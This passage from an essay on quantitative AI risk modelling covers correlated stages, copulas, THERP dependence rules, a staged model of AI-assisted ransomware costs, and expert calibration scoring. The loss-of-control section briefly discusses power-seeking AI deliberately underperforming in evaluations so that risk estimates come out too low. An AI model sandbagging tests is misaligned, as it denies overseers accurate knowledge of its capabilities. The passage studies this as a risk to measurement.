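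Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. If AI accidents lead to regulation and regulation reduces accidents, the analyst can't draw arrows both ways. Analysts usually solve this by giving each variable a separate copy for each period, so that accidents in 2030 affect regulation in 2031, which affects accidents in 2032, but this multiplies the number of tables. When experts describe a problem as a sequence of events, an event tree may suit it better, and Wilkerson and Smith advise choosing the structure that fits the experts' own account. Carlsmith's argument is already such a sequence. The network of AI-assisted cyberattack in the next section also follows a sequence, the steps of an attack.

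### One correlation for all the stages

Some experts are fairly sure that the stages are correlated but can't say why. In that case, the analyst can use a one-factor normal copula, which represents everything the stages have in common by a single number, m, which can be thought of as how dangerous the world is. The model gives m a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

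Each stage gets a hidden score, √r × m + √(1 − r) × e, where e is a separate draw from the same bell curve for each stage. Any two scores then have a correlation of r. The stage happens if its score is above a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the stage has the right probability overall. For a known m, the stages are independent, and the chance that they all happen is a simple product. Averaging over m gives the total:

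P(all) = ∫ φ(m) × ∏ Φ[(zᵢ + √r × m) / √(1 − r)] dm

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The product ∏ runs over the stages. The probability of stage i is pᵢ, and zᵢ is the point on the bell curve's horizontal axis with area pᵢ to its left. A spreadsheet can approximate the integral by adding up the values at closely spaced points.

We can use Carlsmith's six probabilities to show how much the correlation matters only if we treat them as unconditional. They are actually conditional, so his correct total remains 5.1%, and the figures in the table below are not estimates of AI risk. The middle column shows what each correlation implies about two of the premises.

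| Correlation (r) | Chance of premise 5 if premise 3 holds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 48% | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | about 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all six premises hold is 5.7% in a world of average danger, 47% in a world one standard deviation more dangerous, and 0.04% in a world one standard deviation safer. Most of the total probability comes from the dangerous worlds. At a correlation of 1, the total probability reaches the Fréchet limit, which is the probability of the least likely premise.

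The analyst can also use the middle column to choose r, by asking an expert how likely premise 5 would be if premise 3 held and reading off the correlation that matches the answer. But a small difference in the answer can change the total a lot. If an expert who rounds to the nearest 10% says 50%, the unrounded belief could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and the total anywhere from about 9% to 16%. It would be sensible to ask about several pairs of premises, because a single r is too simple if the answers imply very different correlations.

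In that case the analyst can give each stage its own strength of connection to m, which takes six numbers instead of one. The number can be negative for stages that become less likely in a more dangerous world. A single positive r can't represent a pair of stages in which one makes the other less likely, as when serious damage frightens governments into acting.

The choice of copula also matters, because copulas with the same correlations can give different totals. We can test this on the two-world example, where the true total is 26.6%. A one-factor normal copula with the same stage probabilities and correlations gives about 25%, whereas the alternatives considered earlier gave 14.2% and 36.2%. The normal copula is accurate here because the example, like the copula, has a single shared cause that affects every stage equally. It could be much less accurate if, for example, there were a real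 chance that some obstacle would make all the stages impossible.

Touzet and colleagues compare copulas with Bayesian networks. A copula doesn't require a theory of what causes what, but choosing the right one can be difficult. A network shows the causes explicitly as arrows, but these are strong assumptions that are hard to validate fully. For AI catastrophe, experts can at least argue about whether an arrow belongs in a diagram, whereas few could argue about which copula to use.

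### Rules for human error in nuclear plants

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which they wrote for the NRC, contains a method that spares the expert from giving any correlation. It is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and it is the source of the scale of "low", "medium" and "high" dependence described earlier. If an operator makes one mistake, the analyst picks a level of dependence and uses it to raise the probability of the next mistake from its ordinary value, p:

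| Level of dependence | Probability of the next mistake | If p is 1% | If p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 49% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 51% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

These rules are appealing for the stages of a catastrophe because the expert only has to pick a word for the level of dependence. If we leave premise 1 at 65% and adjust the other five premises in Carlsmith's list, with the same misreading as before, the total is 6.2% for low dependence, 8.5% for moderate and 23% for high.

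Under complete dependence, the formula sets every probability after the first to 100%, so the total is the 65% for premise 1. That total is impossible. Premises 3 and 5 each have a 40% chance, so the chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than 40%.

The error is already present at high dependence, although the total of 23% looks reasonable. The first three premises multiply to 65% × 90% × 70%, or 41%, which is more than the 40% chance that premise 3 is supposed to have on its own. The handbook has matching rules for the opposite case, in which doing one task correctly makes the operator more likely to do the next correctly. When both sets of rules are applied, high dependence moves each stage's overall probability halfway towards that of the stage before it, so premise 3 rises from 40% to 56%. The rules preserve the stages' own probabilities only if those are all equal, whereas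 a copula preserves them at any correlation.

This did little harm in the setting for which Swain and Guttmann designed the rules. They write that the tasks in such a problem usually have error probabilities that are equal or differ by a factor of less than three. With larger differences, even the order of the tasks matters. In one of their examples, two highly dependent tasks have error probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. The chance of failing both is 0.5% if the riskier task comes first and 0.05% if it comes second. If the order is unknown and dependence is complete, they recommend averaging the probabilities. For Carlsmith's numbers that gives 64%, which is still impossible.

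Little evidence supports the weights in the formulas. Swain and Guttmann tried several scales and kept the one that gave believable answers for nuclear plants. They rejected a version with evenly spaced levels because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. For two tasks with a 1% error probability, that step would have made a double failure about 25 times as likely. They called their values interim and expected others to revise them.

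Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that engineers still use the same formulas more than 40 years later. They have begun to test the weights with data from students who operated a simulated reactor. For each pair of actions, they calculated how far a first mistake moved the probability of a second towards certainty. In the eight pairs they list, it moved 20% to 100% of the way, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's three middle levels. These results are preliminary because each pair has only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two double failures, and a list of pairs that all include a double failure will tend to overstate the dependence. Still, Yang and Park conclude that no single level can describe such varied results.

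The handbook also advises analysts to use whichever estimate they trust most, and its analysis of the calibration task uses direct judgments of how likely the technician was to become suspicious at each step, instead of the handbook's own formulas. The same advice applies to a staged model of AI catastrophe. If an expert can imagine the world after premise 3 has come true, a direct estimate for premise 4 is better than a standard adjustment based on what seemed believable for control-room errors.

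### How much detail to add

Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models assume independence with little justification, but they warn that the numbers needed to model dependence may be too uncertain to be worth adding. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists. Some of them doubted that the available data could support detailed models, because the results might look more precise while depending heavily on poorly grounded assumptions.

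The worry is reasonable, because with the copula, one rounded answer about one pair of premises left the total anywhere between 9% and 16%. Estimating all 15 correlations separately would require 15 such answers, and the resulting correlations might not be mathematically possible together.

Leaving a correlation out of a model is the same as setting it to zero. When experts have given unconditional probabilities for stages that clearly tend to happen together, zero is probably a worse guess than 0.2 or 0.5, even if nobody can say which of those is closer. A range of 9 to 16% for the total is more useful than a precise 5% that is too low. But if the experts have already conditioned their answers on the earlier stages, adding a correlation would count the dependence twice.

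Adding one shared cause is often a good compromise. Because an AI system's capabilities tend to improve together, a single variable for capability could account for much of the dependence between the steps of an attack. For Carlsmith's premises, the difficulty of alignment could do the same. An analyst can test a second cause by adding it with rough numbers, and can leave it out if the total hardly changes as those numbers vary across the range that experts find plausible.

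The workshop paper recommends keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing their results, as climate scientists do. Models that give different totals may still show that the same safeguard would reduce the total most, which is enough for many decisions. Similar results are weaker evidence when the models share an assumption. With Carlsmith's numbers, the common-cause example, the copula and the THERP rules all give more than 5%, but only because each assumes that the stages tend to happen together.

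## A worked case: a staged model of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattacks suit staged models better than an AI takeover does, because they happen often enough to provide some data and because security specialists already share a list of the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the yearly cost of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project. A human panel made the estimates for only one of the nine, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals copy and encrypt a firm's files and demand payment. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in the role of experts.

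### From nine steps to a yearly cost

Each scenario's total is a product of four factors:

yearly cost = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The third factor is a staged model. Murray and colleagues took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. They used industry surveys, official reports and a specialist's review to estimate a baseline for criminals who get no real help from AI. In the ransomware model, two preparatory steps always succeed, and the most likely values for the other nine are 60, 50, 70, 85, 65, 90, 90, 85 and 80%, which multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, 10 criminal groups making 200 attacks each would succeed 128 times a year and, at about $0.8 million per success, cause $102 million of damage.

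They compare this with reported ransom payments. The baseline implies that the ten groups, about 100 people, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the estimated 3,000 people in the trade would collect $600 million, against a reported $813 million worldwide in 2024. The comparison is crude, but it tests the whole product, including the dependence between steps. If poor conditioning had made the success probability ten times too low, the implied income would also be ten times too low, unless an overestimate in another factor offset the error.

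Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also checked whether a reviewer would notice a bad baseline. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a security specialist, after warning him that some might be false. He objected to all three. But for one they had raised from 50% to 85%, he called the figures only "a little high" and suggested 60%, so the number he was shown may have influenced his estimate.

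### What the panel answered

SaferAI's team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50 and 100% that the true value lay within the range. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then answered again. They didn't have to agree, and the team used only their second answers.

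Every question also described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts assumed that the AI could also solve every easier task. For example, they estimated how likely criminals with full access to an AI were to succeed at a given step if a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest the AI could reliably solve. With ten inputs and five tasks for each, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round.

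The experts estimated P(sᵢ given sᵢ₋₁ and B), where sᵢ is success at step i and B is the benchmark score, which measures what the AI can do. Conditioning on sᵢ₋₁ and conditioning on B are the model's two main ways of handling dependence.

### Is the previous step enough?

The chain rule requires each step's probability given *all* the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues ask for it given only the step before, and argue that the total is the same because an attack fails if any of its steps fails. That isn't enough, because an attacker who fails at step 5 might still succeed at step 7, even though the whole attack needs both. An expert asked about step 8 given success at step 7 may then be averaging over attacks that have already failed. The method does work if no step can succeed after an earlier one has failed, since success at step 7 then implies success at steps 1 to 6.

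The two-world example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all firms are poorly defended, so that each step succeeds 90% of the time, and half are well defended, so that each succeeds 30% of the time. For nine steps, the totals are:

| What the expert assumes at each step | Answer for the ninth step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other steps | 60% | 1.0% |
| Only that the previous step succeeded | 75% | 6.0% |
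| That all earlier steps succeeded | 90% | 19.4% |

Conditioning each stage on only one earlier success gives a much better total than not conditioning at all, but the result is still less than a third of the correct total. This is because one success is weak evidence that a firm is poorly defended, while eight in a row are nearly conclusive.

Murray and colleagues note that attackers may take the ransomware steps in a different order from the list and may repeat some. For instance, on the list, gathering files comes before keeping contact with software inside the firm's network, but an attacker can keep that contact without gathering any files.

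The experts seem to have assumed more than the formula requires. Some gave nearly 100% for the final step with a strong AI, reasoning that attackers who had completed all the previous steps would know the system well. The written reasons for the baseline also mention several earlier successes. The real error is therefore probably much smaller than in the table. Asking for the probability "given that every earlier step has succeeded" would remove the doubt with no extra effort.

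The baseline data have a similar problem. One source for the final step is a finding that 58% of backups fail when firms try to use them. That figure covers backups in general, but a firm that has let intruders through eight earlier steps probably keeps worse ones.

Treating each step as a success or a failure also hides some dependence. An intruder may get in but leave traces that make detection more likely later. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model misses such effects. They add that the network, like the plain chain, is built to give only the probability of the whole attack.

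When an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, the model calculates the chance of success as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which assumes that the techniques are independent. This overstates the chance if both tend to fail against the same firms. For example, if half of firms are poorly defended, and each technique works against 90% of those firms and 30% of well defended ones, the formula gives 84%. The correct figure is 75% if the techniques are independent within each group.

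### Using a benchmark score as a shared cause

Tying every estimate to a benchmark score makes the AI's capability a shared cause of all the steps. Once the score is fixed, the experts no longer need to guess how capable the AI is. But the score doesn't account for other shared causes, such as the firm's defences or the skill of a particular criminal group.

The model uses two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of competition puzzles) and BountyBench (based on real software flaws). Each input depends on whichever benchmark seems more relevant to it. If an analyst is unsure of both scores and draws them separately, the inputs tied to one benchmark will vary independently of those tied to the other, even though the same AI produced both scores. Conditioning each input on both scores would keep the two groups correlated, but with five levels per benchmark it would require 25 estimates per input instead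 of five.

A score also describes an AI's abilities only roughly. One OpenAI system solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

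When the panel discussed ransom negotiations, participants disagreed about whether skill at hacking predicts skill at persuasion. One argument was that earlier AI systems' abilities were closely correlated because they came mostly from training on large amounts of text. Newer systems are trained more through practice on particular kinds of task, so they can become very good at science and programming without writing much better. If that is right, a single capability score explains less of the dependence between steps than it once did. Such a score also stops being useful once AI systems solve the whole benchmark, because stronger and weaker systems then get the same score.

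To save the experts' time, the team left out steps with a baseline of at least 85%. The ransomware model has four such steps. Their baselines multiply to 58.5%, and in the model better AI can't make them more likely to succeed together. Even an AI that made the other five steps certain would therefore raise the success probability from 6.4% to only about 58.5%.

### One expert for each simulation run

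The computer fits a distribution to each expert's best guess and range. For each run, it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This is a simple way to pool the panel's estimates.

Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves the correlation between that expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects AI to change a lot and predicts 50 criminal groups making 500 attacks each, while another predicts 10 groups making 200 each. Their totals are 25,000 and 2,000 attacks, which average 13,500. If the computer drew the number of groups from one expert and the number of attacks from another, the average would be 30 × 350, or 10,500. Some runs would also describe a world that neither expert believes in, such as 50 groups making 200 attacks each. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same attack, so combining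 their answers for separate steps may not describe any real attack.

Within a run, however, the draws are independent, so the simulation leaves out any correlation that arises when an expert is unsure of two steps for the same reason. The baseline ranges for the first two steps, 25–90% and 20–90%, each have a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. If the two draws were perfectly correlated, their covariance would raise the chance of both steps succeeding from about 30% to 34%.

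In a reply under the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, someone writing for the modelling team says that assuming all parameters are independent is a limitation. The team could have used copulas to link inputs such as attack frequency and damage, but this would have required more estimates from experts who were already giving many, and it wasn't clear that the benefit would justify the extra work.

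The number of attackers and their success rate probably need such a link. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers. This would make the product of the averages too low. But AI may also attract less skilled criminals, which would make the product too high. If AI doubled the number of groups from 10 to 20 and the newcomers succeeded half as often, multiplying 20 by the original groups' success rate would overstate the number of successes by a third. An analyst who added a correlation without asking about the newcomers' skill could easily give it the wrong sign.

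### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts seem to have been much more aware than others that they might be wrong. As Murray and colleagues say, though, this doesn't test accuracy. The whole group could be far from the truth, and a specialist with better information might be right to give a narrow range far from the group's average. If the calculation pools dollar amounts with probabilities, some of the correlation may also come from the difference in units.

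A few answers suggest that the exercise was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI's capability made no difference.

The simulated panel was five invented specialists played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, so if the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage are each 55% lower, the total is 91% lower. The human panel's estimates of how much AI multiplies the total were indeed higher, in some cases more than tenfold.

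With AI at the level of October 2025, which is now out of date, the simulated panel's most likely total for ransomware was about $103 million a year, and 90% of runs fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues measure the effect of AI by comparing averages, so AI may still add to the total even though the most likely total is almost the same as the $102 million baseline. The distribution has a long upper tail, which puts its average well above its most likely value.

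The other eight scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts. In two of them, AI at the October 2025 level appears to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their narrow ranges, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline average. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower figure for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

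*Scalable Delphi* (2026) provides some better evidence for the method. It reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between language-model estimates and known benchmark results, and in one comparison the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. But estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still all be too low, and five personas simulated by one model are likely to share its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those that pose it.

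### Adapting the model to loss of control

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say their approach should also suit loss of control, which likewise involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and several parts would have to change to model loss of control.

The first is the list of steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK and no historical cases. Carlsmith's premises could serve as a first list, but they are much broader than ATT&CK's objectives, and another team might divide the path differently. The experts would also need to condition on every earlier step. In Carlsmith's argument, the difficulty of alignment affects premises 3, 4 and 5, so an estimate for premise 5 that assumes only premise 4 leaves out relevant evidence.

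The cost formula wouldn't work for AI catastrophe either. There is no baseline without AI, and permanent disempowerment can happen only once, so the result has to be a probability instead of a yearly cost. With 2,000 ransomware attacks a year, surveys could in principle show what share of firms are poorly defended, but there is no population of worlds to survey to find out how often alignment is hard. The cyber model also leaves out how defenders might respond to better AI, while the world's response to a trillion dollars of damage is central to premise 5.

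In the cyber model, human criminals supply the intent, so capability scores are enough. For loss of control, the experts would also need a measure of how often an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended. Murray and colleagues warn that evaluators may fail to bring out an AI's full abilities in tests, or that the AI may deliberately underperform, which would make the estimates from every risk model built on those tests too low at once. A system that seeks power has an obvious reason to underperform, so the tests may be misleading in exactly the cases that matter.

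The remedy is to include the reliability of the tests as a shared cause. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% if reassuring test results can be trusted and 10% if they can't, and there is a 90% chance that they can. The total is then about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the case in which the results can't be trusted. More precise estimates of the individual steps would hardly change this total unless they also helped to show whether the tests could be trusted.

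## Testing whether the experts are calibrated

Nobody can check an expert's probability that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 until it happens or 2070 passes. But an analyst can test the expert on questions with known answers, called seed questions, and see how well the stated probabilities match those answers. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions, then uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

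The classical model is for uncertain quantities, such as the cost of AI accidents in a given year. Most stages of a catastrophe are yes-or-no events, which have to be scored differently. But a staged model usually has some numerical inputs too, and the panels that have used the classical model provide a large record of how well working experts are calibrated.

### From three numbers to a weight

For each seed question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose the question is how many AI incidents a public database will record next year, and the expert answers 200, 350 and 800. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 200, a 45% chance that it is between 200 and 350, a 45% chance that it is between 350 and 800, and a 5% chance that it is above 800. If the expert is calibrated, the four intervals will contain, on average, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values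 over 20 such questions.

A quick check is to count an expert's misses, meaning true values outside the range from the expert's 5% quantile to their 95% quantile. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that a calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more misses in ten questions, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

The calibration score uses all four intervals. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fall in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares of 5, 45, 45 and 5%. The analyst measures the gap between them with

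I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

which is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. If a calibrated expert answers M independent questions, 2 × M × I roughly follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the area under that curve beyond the expert's own value. In other words, it is the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

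If one of ten true values falls below an expert's range, four fall in each of the middle intervals, and one falls above, the shares are 10, 40, 40 and 10%. I is then 2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. The curve has 83% of its area beyond that point, so the score is 0.83. No expert can score higher with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval. If the shares are 30, 20, 20 and 30%, I is 0.75, multiplying by 20 gives 15, and the score is about 0.002.

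| True values in each interval, out of ten | Calibration score | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | None |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Ranges perhaps too wide |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | Ranges perhaps too narrow |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 0.003 | Estimates always too low |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | Ranges far too narrow |

The expert in the fourth row has one miss, the number expected from a calibrated expert. But every true value is above the expert's median, a bias that counting misses doesn't detect.

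Differences between two good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions, with one miss on each side. One of them also gets four medians exactly right. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as below it, so the shares of true values in this expert's four intervals become 10, 60, 20 and 10%, and the score is 0.39 instead of 0.83. The paper also shows that the chi-square curve is a poor approximation with only ten questions, and suggests treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

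An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model has a second score, for information. The analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates how far the expert's distribution is from an even spread over it. The formula is the one for I, with 5, 45, 45 and 5% in place of s, and the fraction of the background range that each interval covers in place of p. On a background range of 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. A high score doesn't always mean a narrow range, though. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

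An expert's combined score is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to their combined scores. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting weighted average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the average the highest combined score.

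Calibration matters much more than information in practice. Colson and Cooke note that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If the experts in the first and last rows of the table had information scores of 0.6 and 1.8, the expert in the last row would get less than 1% of the weight, even without a cut-off.

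Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions on subjects such as fish catches, and the true answers later appeared in government reports. One specialist scored 0.45 for calibration, another 0.10, and the other seven less than 0.001. The first two got all the weight, split 65% to 35%. Their weighted average scored 0.93 on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for a plain average of all nine. The two averages gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the plain average's 90% ranges were 34% wider.

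### How well working experts do

Most experts score badly on calibration. The Delft database, compiled by Cooke and Louis Goossens, contains the results of 45 panels that used the classical model up to 2006. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 later panels, on subjects that include volcanoes and airport safety. Only 87 of the 320 experts on these later panels scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extends this set to 49 panels and 516 experts, about a quarter of whom scored above 0.05.

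Reputation is a poor substitute for testing the experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched their experience and publications but not their performance.

*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes a panel of nine specialists convened to help the Australian Department of Defence estimate how many aircraft of a new type it would lose in service. The specialists answered 14 seed questions. Like the cyberattack panel, they gave a range, a best guess and their confidence in the range for each question, and the analysts then adjusted every range to 90% confidence. The typical expert's adjusted ranges contained the true value on only 5 of the 14 questions (36%). Neither experience nor self-ratings seemed to predict who would do well, though it is hard to tell with nine people.

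A plain average of the nine experts' distributions did far better, with ranges that contained the true value on 13 of the 14 questions. Averaging widens the ranges when experts disagree, and the averaged ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. After a group discussion, eight of the nine experts improved their ranges, which typically contained two or three more true values than before, but six still scored below 0.05.

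If the cyberattack panelists were as overconfident as the Australian specialists, their individual ranges were much too narrow. The pooled result may have been less affected, because the simulation drew on all the experts.

### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave a higher combined score than equal weights on the seed questions in 31 of 33 panels. This comparison is biased toward performance weights, however, because the analyst chose them to do well on those same questions.

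Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold back two, and Cooke and colleagues average the results over every such split. Performance weights still get the higher combined score in 42 of 49 panels, but only because they give narrower ranges. Their average calibration score is 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both scores are good, so an analyst who wants a precise answer might reasonably choose performance weights, but has less reason to if the main concern is to avoid missing an extreme outcome.

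The gain from performance weights depends mostly on how well calibrated the best expert is. In panels where that person's calibration score is above 0.5, the weights roughly double the combined score on the held-back questions. In other panels, they raise it by about 20%. If nobody on a panel about AI catastrophe is well calibrated, the gain will probably be small.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there are 560 ways to hold back three questions. Eight of the experts got some weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights from one panel.

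Robert Clemen and others have used a different test. They remove one seed question at a time and score the weighted average on the missing question. Cooke objects that this test is biased against performance weights. For example, the expert in the third row of the table scores 0.31 with three misses. Removing one of the two low misses raises the score to 0.73, so the expert gains influence on the question he or she got wrong.

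Experts seem to differ in skill, at least in many panels, so the differences in their scores are probably not mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each of 49 panels a thousand times, so that an invented expert might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels.

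It is much less certain that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions of interest. Analysts ask experts those questions because nobody knows the answers, and according to Colson and Cooke, the true values later became available for only two of the 45 early panels and none of the 33 later ones. They also report that general-knowledge questions make bad seeds, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores don't predict performance in the expert's own field. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both large analyses, so more tests by other people would be valuable.

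### Scores for yes-or-no stages

Carlsmith's premise 5, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, will either happen or not, so it has no 5% or 95% quantile, and neither outcome would prove that 40% was the wrong probability. Cooke proposed a version of the classical model for events, but Hanea and Nane report that few people have used it and that it needs many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing events and quantities in one exercise.

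Forecasts of events are usually judged by their Brier score. The analyst counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The squared errors in the experiment on the 1992 election were Brier scores.

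An expert who wants a good Brier score should give an honest answer. If the expert believes that the probability is q but says p, the score he or she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the same whatever the expert says. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. Suppose 60 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

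To examine calibration alone, the analyst can draw a reliability curve by grouping similar forecasts, such as all those near 70%, and plotting the share that came true against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If the forecaster is overconfident, events given a 90% probability might happen 75% of the time, and events given a 10% probability might happen 25% of the time.

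A useful reliability curve requires many resolved questions. If a calibrated expert gives ten events a 70% chance each, anything from five to nine of them could easily happen. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes more than 80 forecasts at the 70% level alone. Conditional questions require even more, because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. On Carlsmith's figures, there is a 13.5% chance that the first four premises all hold. If the conditions in the seed questions were that unlikely, an analyst would need about 600 questions to get 80 that could be scored.

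The Brier score is also a poor guide to how much an error in one stage changes the total. If the right probability for a stage is 10% and an expert says 1%, the total is a tenth of what it should be, but the expected Brier score rises by only 0.008. If the right probability is 60% and the expert says 50%, the expected score rises slightly more, by 0.01, but the total is only a sixth too low. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes the first error about seven times as heavily as the second, so it suits staged models with small probabilities better.

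### Scoring judgements of dependence

If experts also estimate correlations, the analyst can score those too. In the experiment on power-station emissions, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues compared each participant's correlation matrix with the true one by using the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If A is the true matrix, B is the expert's, and the quantities have a normal copula, the distance is

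d = √[1 − det(A)^(1/4) × det(B)^(1/4) / det((A + B)/2)^(1/2)]

The dependence-calibration score is 1 − d, so a perfect answer scores 1. Here "det" is the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix. For two quantities with correlation r, the determinant of their correlation matrix is 1 − r².

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the expert says 0.3. The determinants of the two correlation matrices are 0.36 and 0.91. Averaging the matrices gives a correlation of 0.55 and a determinant of 0.6975. The fraction in the formula is 0.775 × 0.977 / 0.835, or 0.906. The distance is the square root of 1 − 0.906, or 0.31, so the score is 0.69.

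| Expert's answer when the true correlation is 0.8 | Dependence-calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| −0.8 | 0.37 |

An answer of 0.95 is much closer to 0.8 than an answer of 0.3 is, but it scores slightly worse than 0.3. A correlation of 0.95 leaves very little room for the two quantities to move separately, and in reality they often do.

In one of the experiment's two groups, the classical model would have given all the weight to a single participant, who had a calibration score of 0.71 for ordinary ranges but dependence-calibration scores of only 0.12 and 0.07 on the first and second tasks. On the first task, an equally weighted average of the group's matrices scored 0.66, and weighting the participants by their dependence-calibration scores raised this to 0.95. But Morales-Nápoles and colleagues used the same matrix to set the weights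 and to measure the improvement, so the result is biased upward, as in the earlier comparison.

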